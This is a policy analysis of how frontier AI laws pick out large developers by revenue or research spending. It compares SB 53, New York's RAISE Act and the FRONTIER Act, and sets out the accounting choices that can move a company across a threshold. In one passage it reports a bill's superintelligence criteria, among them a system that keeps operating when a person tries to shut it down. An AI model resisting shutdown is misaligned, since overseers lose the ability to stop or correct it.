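# Choosing a size metric to define covered frontier AI developers

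## What a size trigger is and which ones exist

A size trigger is a rule that applies a law to a company because the company is large. American financial regulation has long set different requirements for institutions of different sizes, and legislators now apply the same approach to companies that build the most capable AI systems. In California and New York, a developer has the heaviest duties only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. A bill in the US House of Representatives combines revenue with spending on AI development. The quantity that such a law measures is its size metric, and the amount above which the duties apply is the threshold, or line.

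Companies that are similar in size on one metric can differ greatly on another. An AI laboratory may spend billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything, while an old software company with large sales may spend little on AI. So the choice of metric partly determines which companies have to comply.

### Why a law would pick out companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues for a threshold based on the company. It argues that the main alternative, a threshold based on the amount of computing used to train a model, is a poor and worsening guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that performs better the longer it computes on a question after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost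 certainly fell below the usual training threshold. Some risks also have little to do with any one model. For example, a developer may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. The paper also argues that companies change more slowly than models, so a company-based threshold should need less revision, and legislators without technical training can follow the changes. It contrasts banking, where one failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, with medicines, which regulators approve one at a time because a pill does not change after it ships.

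A law could instead apply to any company whose model shows a dangerous ability. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, does roughly this. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that triggers of this kind give a company a reason not to look for such an ability, since finding it would bring the company under the law. This is a strong objection to using one in a disclosure law, which is meant to bring such findings out.

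They also concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a size test will miss the small companies that have them. They argue that the largest developers will still pose risks of their own, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. A size trigger therefore depends on dangerous abilities staying concentrated in large developers, which could change. When they wrote, the most advanced systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and some five to ten American firms built them.

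### Why most laws add a model test

California, New York and the House bill all apply two tests. The first is whether the company is a frontier developer, meaning that it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model counts towards the total. The second test, on size, applies only to companies that pass the first.

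Combining a revenue test with a model test excludes companies that either test alone would cover. A revenue test alone would cover many supermarket chains and insurers that take in more than $500 million a year and have never trained a model. A model test with a fixed training-compute threshold would cover more small developers every year as computing gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe this as perhaps the most common criticism of a training-compute threshold in California's earlier debate.

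A company is covered only if it meets both tests, so a very rich developer whose models all stay under 10^26 operations is exempt from every duty, however capable those models are. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the combination as a sensible intermediate step but point out that it keeps some of the drawbacks of the compute threshold.

The paper's sample clause has no model test. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the prior calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one, on research meant to produce general-purpose AI models. This spending metric excludes a supermarket chain, for example, because the chain spends nothing on such research. Revenue, valuation and headcount would always need a second test because they don't separate AI developers from other large companies.

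### The size tests in force and proposed

California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Their size tests are now identical, based on a comparison of the statutory definitions at Counsel Stack, a legal research site, with the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has two size tiers. Everything in the table except the Ball and Ramakrishnan clause also requires a model above 10^26 operations.

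| Rule | Size metric and amount | Status, December 2026 | Duties that come with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | In force | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; publish summaries of risk assessments with new models; send the state a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
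| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Enacted; enforcement from January 2027 | California's duties, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, both over 36 months | House bill in committee; one of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it | Framework, yearly independent audit, registration, reports of catastrophic risk |
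| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending, both over 36 months | Same bill | All of the "large" duties, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |
| Utah HB 286 | Revenue of at least $500 million a year | Failed in 2026; its sponsor plans to bring it back | Public safety plan; child protection plan for widely used chatbots |
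| Ball and Ramakrishnan sample clause | More than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development, spent or planned | Scholarly proposal | None fixed; options run from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the state's legislature passed a frontier safety bill shortly before June 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related statutes that the federal bill aims to displace.

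According to Morrison Foerster, California and New York require every frontier developer, whatever its size, to publish a basic transparency report with each new model and to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The additional requirements for large developers are mostly the framework and the risk assessments. A large developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research, whatever their budgets.

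The FRONTIER Act has the same base layer, with no revenue floor. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model from a frontier developer of any size, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The audit and outside verification requirements apply to the two upper tiers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, puts the "very large" tier at roughly five companies.

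Utah came close to copying the state model. HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, will return to the legislature as a senator. He told a Washington panel in December that he would reintroduce the bill in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

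### What the new Congress may do with the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further step in September. Unless the bill passes in the last weeks of this Congress, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

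By then Democrats will have taken control of the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate in November. It also cites a Politico account that Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Those changes would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

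The largest change is to preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text by the end of November. None of the changes reported so far affects the size tests, so the July figures remain the best guide to what a new bill would contain.

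A Democratic House is likely to take up some version of it. Whether it would become law is much less certain, because President Trump can veto it and his administration has favoured a light national standard. Crowell & Moring expects frontier safety to be a priority and thinks bipartisan agreement is possible, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

Whether federal law preempts state law also determines how many size metrics a company must track. Under the July text, the federal tests would largely replace the states' $500 million threshold. If federal law were only a floor, both could apply at once, and they don't cover all the same companies. A frontier developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI development spending over three years would count as large under California's law but not under the federal tests. A developer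 with $300 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the same periods would count as large only under the federal tests.

### Five tests for a metric

We judge each candidate metric by five questions. The first matters most, because a metric that picks out the wrong companies is useless even if anyone can audit it and no company can fake it.

1. Does it track the ability to build dangerous systems? Every size metric is a stand-in, and it can fail by catching companies that pose no unusual danger or by missing companies that do. The FRONTIER Act contains a usable standard for this. The official who adjusts its thresholds must choose the level that best takes in developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. Catastrophic risk there means, in short, a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over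 $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

2. Is it defined the same way by everyone? Two companies with the same business should arrive at the same figure, and so should two states looking at one company. Training compute does badly here. Ball and Ramakrishnan list open questions such as whether computing spent on making synthetic training data counts, or whether a failed run that restarts from a checkpoint counts twice. States could answer differently, and then a model would be covered in one state and exempt next door. Metrics in dollars have accounting rules behind them, but a statute still has to choose among those rules. SB 53 defines twelve terms and the FRONTIER Act twenty-two, and "gross revenues" is on neither list, although the federal bill does define AI development spending.

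3. Can an outsider check it? The outsider may be a regulator, a journalist or a competitor. This matters more where the regulator is weak, and the Canary Institute's commentary points out that the FRONTIER Act gives the new AI office at the Commerce Department no power to subpoena records or demand documents. Such an office would depend heavily on figures that companies already publish or file for other purposes. Listed companies publish audited accounts, while a private laboratory usually does not.

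4. Is it stable over time? A company's own figure may jump over the line one year and fall back the next. The length of the lookback period affects this: California uses one calendar year, while the FRONTIER Act uses a rolling 36 months and repeats the calculation every month. The line itself also ages as prices and technology change. The federal bill orders a review at least every two years but allows the thresholds only to rise. That suits a metric that inflates. It suits the computing line badly if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and the Canary Institute wants officials to be able to lower that line instead.

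5. Is it hard to manipulate? A company can change the real quantity or just the reported one. Cutting research to stay under a line costs a developer the very thing it competes on. Moving the same research into a sister company, or booking it under another heading, may cost little more than legal fees. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to look through artificial corporate structures, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Their answer is convincing for crude splits. It is less so for accounting choices, which leave the corporate structure as it was and may look perfectly ordinary from outside.

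## Revenue

Under SB 53, in the codified text at Counsel Stack, a frontier developer counts as large if its gross revenues for the previous calendar year, added to those of its affiliates, came to more than $500 million. The statute doesn't define gross revenues, so a company near the threshold must decide whether to use recognised revenue or run rate, whether to count a sale through a partner at the customer's price or at its own share, whether to count sales outside California, and whether to count sales unrelated to AI. The wording settles the first question fairly well and the last two by implication. It doesn't settle how to count partner sales, which can move a company across the threshold.

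### Recognised revenue or run rate

Recognised revenue is the amount that accounting rules allow a company to record for what it delivered in a period. Run rate is a projection of annual revenue from a much shorter period. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, multiplies its usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, according to the National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO different balance sheets make comparison difficult*.

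The faster a company grows, the more its run rate exceeds its recognised revenue. If sales grow 16% a month, the run rate in December (that month's sales times twelve) is about twice the year's total sales. Gaps of that size are common at AI laboratories. Anthropic recognised $386 million of revenue in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), but *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) puts its run rate at about $1 billion at the start of 2025. *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董, 2026), a Chinese article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, gives OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue as about $35 billion, half the run rate the company hopes to reach by the end of the year.

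SB 53 almost certainly means recognised revenue, because its test covers a calendar year that has ended, and a run rate in December mostly describes sales the company has not made yet. The drawback is that coverage lags behind a company's growth. If California's test had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been below the threshold all year because its 2024 revenue was $386 million, although its run rate in January was already about twice the threshold.

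A run-rate test would have covered Anthropic sooner, but it would also cover some companies by accident. Suppose a developer takes in $30 million in every four-week period of the year except one, when it takes in $40 million. At the end of that period its run rate is $520 million, although its revenue for the year is $400 million. No accounting standard defines how to calculate run rate. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its run rate is seasonal and includes money from customers it later cuts off for breaking its rules, as The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes.

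### Gross or net of a partner's share

Many businesses buy access to AI models through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer. Suppose a developer sells $600 million of model access this way in a year and has no other revenue. The cloud company keeps 30%, or $180 million. The developer is a large frontier developer if it books the gross $600 million as revenue, but not if it books the net $420 million. Its customers and models are the same either way, and so is its profit, because a developer that books the gross amount also books the cloud company's $180 million as an expense.

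Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from contracts with customers, the choice between the two depends on who controls the service just before the customer receives it. A company that controls the service is the principal and records the full price. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide it is an agent and records its fee or commission. Signs of control include having the main responsibility for delivering the service, bearing the risk of unsold stock, and setting the price. In the example, a developer that runs the model, sets the price and answers to customers when the service fails has a good case for recording $600 million. If the cloud company does those things on its own machines, the developer would normally record $420 million.

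When a customer bought $1 of usage through a cloud partner, OpenAI counted the 20 cents it received and Anthropic counted the whole dollar, according to people cited by the news site Semafor. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), explains the difference by the same test of control and responsibility. Anthropic told CNBC that it regards itself as the principal in these sales and the cloud platforms as distribution channels, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars* (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI treated Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and that both treatments comply with US accounting rules.

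OpenAI books some revenue net, but it also paid Microsoft 20% of its own revenue and reported that revenue before deducting the payment. A company can therefore book revenue gross on one contract and net on another.

The size of the partner's cut determines how many companies this affects. For a developer that sells only through a partner, the table shows the range of customer sales that would put it over a $500 million line under gross booking but not under net booking.

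| Partner keeps | Developer receives per dollar | Range in which booking decides coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84 cents | $500 million to $595 million |
| 30% | 70 cents | $500 million to $714 million |
| 80% | 20 cents | $500 million to $2.5 billion |

All three rates are realistic. Anthropic paid its cloud platforms about 16% of its marketplace sales in 2025, or roughly $351 million on $2.16 billion, by the calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The rate seems to have risen since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners grew by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase is about a third of its cloud sales in the period, although some of the money may have gone to other resellers. The 80% row matches OpenAI's earlier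 terms on Azure, under which a developer could have had $2.5 billion in customer sales without crossing California's revenue threshold.

Mint's *OpenAI leaked memo slams Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, alleged in an April 2026 memo that gross booking inflated Anthropic's $30 billion run rate by roughly $8 billion. That would mean partners kept about 27% of Anthropic's sales. Anthropic's later filing doesn't support so high a figure. The company spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships combined in the first half of 2026, against $16.3 billion of revenue, so partner fees took at most a fifth. Semafor cites one unnamed person as saying that gross booking would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, not Anthropic's.

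The word "gross" in SB 53 ordinarily means revenue before expenses, so a principal cannot subtract its partner's fee. But it doesn't clearly tell an agent to add money that it never received or recorded. The natural reading is that revenue means what the company's accounts show, in which case two developers with identical sales can fall on opposite sides of the revenue threshold. A legislature could fix this by counting the price that customers pay for access to the developer's models, whoever bills them. An agent might then need its partner's sales records, because it may not know what the partner charged.

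### Worldwide sales and sales outside AI

The definition does not limit revenue to California, so on a plain reading it counts worldwide sales. Counting only California sales would cover far fewer companies. A developer that made a tenth of its sales to Californians would not cross a $500 million threshold until its worldwide sales passed $5 billion. Counting only US sales would also exclude some developers. Reuters reports that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025. A developer with that US share and $700 million in worldwide revenue would have about $467 million in US revenue, which is below the threshold.

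Counting only in-state revenue would also require a rule for locating each sale. For example, a bank in New York may buy model access through a cloud account registered in Delaware for programmers in India. Using worldwide revenue avoids that problem and gives every state the same number. It also suits a risk law better, since where a developer's customers live has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

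SB 53 doesn't separate AI revenue from other revenue either. A search engine's advertising sales or a car maker's car sales count in full if the company has also trained a frontier model. Anthropic has proposed a narrower test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research.

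Counting only AI revenue excludes a company that earns a lot from other businesses and has only a small AI business, but it is hard to decide which revenue comes from AI. Suppose an office-software company with 8 million subscribers adds an AI assistant and raises its price from $20 to $25 a month. If only the increase counts as AI revenue, the company earns $480 million a year from AI and falls below the threshold. If the whole subscription counts, it earns $2.4 billion and is far above it. Advertising is harder still, because a model may choose which advertisement each person sees without anyone paying for the model. Companies already choose how much to disclose about their AI revenue, and their disclosures vary so much that a working paper, *Reconciling enterprise AI revenue 2025*, sorts them into six grades of detail.

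For a disclosure law, total revenue seems a better metric than AI-only revenue. It covers some companies whose AI sales are small, but those companies have trained a frontier model and can afford to write a safety framework. Under an AI-only metric, they would argue with the state over how much of a subscription's price counts as AI revenue. That metric makes more sense where the duties are so expensive that a company with a small AI business might give it up rather than comply.

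### Where the $500 million came from

SB 53 originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, says the bill's authors raised it to $500 million "to address opposition concerns". It gives no calculation of risk or compliance costs to support either figure.

The increase was one of several changes that weakened the bill. The same amendments dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. Business groups opposed the new bill or wanted further amendments, while Anthropic supported it.

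Anthropic, a leading laboratory, had $386 million in revenue in 2024, which is between the old and new thresholds. A law with the old $100 million threshold would therefore have covered it a year earlier than one with the new threshold.

Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, which only the Legislature can make. Until it does, the $500 million threshold stays fixed in nominal dollars, so inflation and market growth will slowly bring more developers over it.

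### What proves a revenue figure

Audited annual accounts are the best evidence of revenue. An outside accountant tests a sample of the company's sales against contracts, invoices and payments, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the accounting standard. The company's ledger, its tax returns and the statements that cloud partners send with their payments are weaker evidence. A regulator can check these against one another. For example, a payment that Amazon records as going to a developer should also appear in the developer's bank account.

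Private companies need not publish their revenue. Outsiders had no audited figures for Anthropic's earnings before its prospectus became public, as an analyst points out in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. They had to rely on announcements and leaks, which can be badly wrong. Press reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion; Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion. OpenAI is over $500 million on either figure. But if reports on a smaller company differed by the same proportion, one might put its revenue at $650 million and the other at about $464 million, and its coverage would depend on which was right.

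Going public solves much of this for the companies that do it. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and would be the first standalone frontier laboratory to list, while OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). US securities law requires such a filing to include audited annual accounts and makes companies liable for false statements in it. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard warning that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has judged its accuracy.

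An audit also cannot make two companies' revenue comparable. Auditors check that a company has applied the principal-or-agent rule reasonably, but reasonable accountants can reach different conclusions when a contract has features of both arrangements. Two developers with the same amount of business could report $420 million and $600 million, and both figures could pass an audit.

### Whether companies would shrink on paper

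The best-known evidence that firms keep reported revenue below a regulatory threshold comes from Spain, where a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms more closely once their operating revenue exceeds €6 million. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) examined company accounts from 1999 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as revenue rises, so the paper estimated that curve from firms well away from the threshold and compared it with the actual number of firms near it. It found a clear excess just below €6 million, which economists call bunching, and attributed it to firms avoiding scrutiny.

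Bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. A paper trail makes cheating harder, but the paper's explanation is that it also helps close monitoring catch more, so firms in those industries have more to lose by crossing the threshold. Sales of model access to businesses leave a thorough trail, which suggests that good records alone won't stop developers from wanting to stay below a revenue threshold.

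The Spanish result does not carry over completely. Those firms were avoiding closer tax inspection, which can cost them money directly, while SB 53 mostly requires documents. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, and a company growing at that pace goes from $450 million to $500 million in yearly revenue in about two weeks. It could not stay just below the line for long without turning customers away, though a slow-growing developer could. There are also too few frontier developers to detect the pattern statistically, because the Spanish method needs many firms near the line.

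The cheapest way for a developer to lower its reported revenue would be to rewrite a partner contract. In the earlier example, a developer that hands pricing and customer service to its cloud partner may become an agent, and its reported revenue then drops from $600 million to $420 million with no loss of profit. Companies already rewrite such terms for ordinary commercial reasons. The Information reports that when OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal in 2026, Microsoft stopped sharing 20% of its Azure sales of OpenAI's models with OpenAI. Such a change can remove a stream of revenue from a developer's accounts while the same customers keep using the same models.

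For now the leading laboratories have the opposite motive, because they want investors to see large numbers. Dresser's complaint about Anthropic was that its revenue looked too big. Their motive gives some protection against understatement, but the protection is weakest for a developer with private backers, few customers and no plan to list its shares.

### Sales as a stand-in for danger

Supporters of a revenue threshold can say that it keeps heavy duties off start-ups, that every business knows the measure, and that auditors already check it. The last two points hold for the companies that are easiest to classify anyway, such as Google's parent company, which publishes audited accounts and is hundreds of billions of dollars over the threshold. The hard cases are private companies near $500 million, whose revenue figures depend on accounting judgements and may not be public.

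The point about start-ups is the strongest of the three. A company with few sales may have no compliance staff and must pay for reports with investors' money. But revenue doesn't distinguish a start-up with twenty employees from a laboratory that also has few sales but has billions in the bank.

A developer can be small by revenue but very large by spending, as Anthropic was in 2024. It recognised $386 million of revenue and made an operating loss of $2.98 billion, according to Financial Express, which implies costs of about $3.4 billion. Its revenue rose twelvefold the next year, but that does not mean its models became twelve times as dangerous. Revenue comes when customers find a use for a model, usually some time after the developer has built it. A developer that keeps its best model for its own research, or gives its models away, may never earn revenue that reflects what it has built.

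Revenue works tolerably well for excusing companies that cannot afford the duties, but badly for finding those that can build dangerous systems. In California, developers that it misses still owe basic transparency and incident reports, which limits the damage. Legislators can close more of the gap by adding a second measure, provided that meeting either one is enough for coverage. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to pass both a revenue floor and a spending test, so a laboratory that sells nothing stays out of both upper tiers however much it spends. Anthropic's framework joins its tests with "or", so such a laboratory would be covered once its research spending passed $1 billion a year. Anthropic itself would probably have been covered in 2024 because of its spending.

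## Research and development spending

A test based on research spending can cover a laboratory that a revenue test misses, but legislators, accountants and tax authorities all define research differently. The same laboratory's spending can be above $1 billion under one definition and well below it under another.

### Two legal definitions

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause sets a threshold of $1 billion in research spending, actual or planned, in a year. It defines research by its purpose, as "any activity intended to develop or train" advanced AI models on large and varied datasets. The stated or foreseeable aim must be a model that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better.

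The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. The definition covers these amounts whether the company expenses them (charges them against profit at once) or capitalises them (records an asset and spreads the cost over several years).

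The FRONTIER Act's definition covers many more kinds of AI than the sample clause does. It uses the federal definition of artificial intelligence, which includes almost any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set. Suppose a car maker has trained one language model above 10^26 operations for $150 million and has spent $1.2 billion on self-driving software over three years. Under the FRONTIER Act, it has $1.35 billion of AI development spending and counts as a large frontier developer. Under the sample clause, it has at most $150 million, because driving software is not meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.

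The two definitions also differ on security. Testing a model during development easily fits the sample clause, but guarding a finished model against theft is hard to describe as an activity intended to develop or train it. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on both. Running finished models for customers uses the same kind of chips as training, but neither definition mentions its cost.

### Definitions that companies already use

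Companies already calculate research spending for their accounts and their tax returns. A statute could save work by adopting one of those figures, but each leaves out spending that matters for AI.

ASC 730, the US accounting standard for research and development, covers work to develop or significantly improve a product, service or process, according to KPMG's handbook *Research and development* (2025). Designing and testing alternative versions of a product counts, but routine testing during commercial production, routine refinement of an existing product, and adapting a product to one customer's needs do not. For an AI developer, comparing candidate models before release counts as R&D, while checking a released model for faults mostly does not.

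The international accounting standard, IAS 38, applies to listed companies in most countries outside the United States. It requires a company to expense research costs but to capitalise development costs once it can show, among other conditions, that the project is technically feasible, likely to produce economic benefits and adequately funded. A developer that meets those conditions reports a smaller R&D expense in the year it does the work and a larger one later, as it gradually writes off the asset.

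The US research tax credit has the narrowest definition of research spending, because that definition determines how much tax a company saves. It counts taxable wages, tangible supplies, payments to rent computers and usually 65% of what the company pays outside researchers. It excludes research done abroad and research that someone else funds.

| Cost | Ball and Ramakrishnan clause | FRONTIER Act | ASC 730 | IAS 38 | US research credit |
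|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Yes, for general-purpose AI | Yes, for any AI | Yes | Yes, but part may be capitalised | Taxable wages for work in the US |
| Share-based pay | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes, but part may be capitalised | Only when taxed as wages |
| Equipment | Probably the full price | Full price | Yearly depreciation, or full price if it has no other use | Yearly depreciation | No, but rented computers count |
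| Bought-in research | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the company that pays | Yes, for the company that pays | Usually 65% |
| Licensed data | Yes | Yes | Full price if for one project only, otherwise spread | Spread over its useful life | Generally no |

Share-based pay is the largest gap in both legal definitions. Embark, an accounting consultancy, lists stock compensation among the staff costs included in research under ASC 730. But a company that grants share options hands over no cash, so it could argue that it has not "spent" anything, or that it has not "paid or incurred" anything until an employee exercises the options. Accountants also normally fix an option's value when the company grants it, while the tax rules use the employee's gain on exercise, which can be many times larger if the company has grown. A statute should count share-based pay at its accounting value. Otherwise a laboratory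 could reduce its counted research spending by paying researchers in shares instead of cash.

Under ASC 730, a company that hires a contractor to do research records the expense as the contractor does the work, regardless of when the company pays. In an example from PwC's *Issues and Solutions for Pharmaceutical and Life Sciences*, a company that will pay $3 million only on completion still records the cost as the work proceeds. The contractor records no research expense, because ASC 730 excludes work done for others under contract. KPMG describes a similar result for some funding deals, in which a company treats the project as work for its backer if the backer bears the risk of failure. A company that trains frontier models only on commission could therefore report no research spending, although its staff know how to build them. Both legal definitions avoid this problem because the contractor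 still spends money on training, even if a customer reimburses it.

For equipment and data, the accounting rules mainly affect when the cost counts as R&D spending. Under ASC 730, a company expenses the whole price immediately if the purchase has no use beyond the project. General-purpose chips almost always have other uses, so only their depreciation counts each year. KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026) applies the same test to licensed training data and notes that US accounting rules have no specific guidance on data.

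Software rules complicate the American figure further. Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026) explains that no accounting standard is specific to AI, so companies apply several older ones. Under these, KPMG classes software that customers can use only online as "internal-use" software, including some popular AI applications. Once managers have committed the money and completion is probable, the developer must capitalise the direct costs of such software. It still expenses indirect costs, such as cloud computing not dedicated to the project. US rules don't specify which heading the expensed costs go under, although many companies that sell online software choose research and development. Two laboratories doing the same work can therefore follow the rules and still report different research totals.

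The rules are also changing, with a revised standard on internal-use software removing one of the conditions for capitalising costs. The standard becomes mandatory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, but companies may adopt it earlier, so competitors may use different rules for a year or two. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by ignoring whether a cost is expensed or capitalised, and any law that uses a spending metric should do the same.

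### One budget under four definitions

The totals can differ greatly even for an ordinary budget. For example, a laboratory might work mostly on general-purpose models and have a small team building a weather-forecasting model. All its staff are in the United States, and none exercises share options this year. Its new servers and licensed data both have other uses and last five years. None of its training costs can be capitalised as software. The figures are in millions of dollars.

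| Item | Outlay | FRONTIER Act | Ball and Ramakrishnan clause | ASC 730 expense | US research credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, general-purpose models | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Share options for the same staff | 100 (no cash) | 0 or 100 | 0 or 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Rented computing for training | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Servers bought for research | 200 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 0 |
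| Licensed data | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Outside firms testing new models | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 39 |
| Guarding models against theft | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weather model, salaries and rented computing | 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| **Total** | | **1,040 or 1,140** | **860 or 960** | **880** | **709** |

At a threshold of $1 billion a year, the FRONTIER definition covers this laboratory and the sample clause does not, whether or not the options count. The difference is the $180 million spent on the weather model and the security work, which only the FRONTIER definition counts.

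Under IAS 38, the laboratory would also report $880 million if it capitalised no development costs. If $200 million of its salaries and computing met the conditions for capitalisation, the reported expense would fall to about $680 million, plus any of the new asset written off in the first year.

The FRONTIER Act sets the line for its "large" tier at $1 billion over 36 months. A laboratory spending at the rate above would cross it before the end of its first year under the bill's definition, and in its second year under any of the others. The choice of definition matters more at the $10 billion line for the "very large" tier, which requires continuing outside assessment. Over three years, a developer ten times the size of that laboratory would spend at least $10.4 billion under the bill's definition, but no more than $9.6 billion if Congress used the wording of the sample clause.

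### Splitting shared costs in a large company

The example assumes that every cost clearly belongs to one project, but many of a conglomerate's costs are shared. The same data centre may serve language-model, advertising and drug-discovery teams, and one group of engineers may maintain software for all of them. Someone has to decide how much of each shared cost counts.

Suppose a technology group spends $400 million directly on general-purpose models and $1.5 billion on a computing cluster that several teams share. The general-purpose team uses 35% of the cluster's chip-hours but employs 45% of the researchers who use it. If the group allocates the cluster's cost by chip-hours, the team's share is $525 million and total spending on general-purpose models is $925 million. If it allocates the cost by staff, the share is $675 million and the total is $1.075 billion. Both methods are defensible,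 so a group that wants to stay under a $1 billion threshold will choose chip-hours.

The FRONTIER definition makes some of this unnecessary. Because it covers all AI, the group needn't separate spending on language models from spending on systems that rank advertisements, and the cluster's full cost counts if every team uses it to develop AI. But the group still has to separate AI from other computing, and development from serving customers. If a cluster answers users' questions by day and trains models at night, its cost has to be divided between the two uses. The bill's only guidance on how to do this is the word "attributable", which could support several methods.

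Audited accounts help only a little in measuring a company's AI research spending. ASC 730 lets a company include indirect costs that are clearly related to research, but the published figure is one total for all research, and the audit does not verify how much of it went to AI. To find that amount, a regulator would need internal records such as chip-usage logs and staff time sheets.

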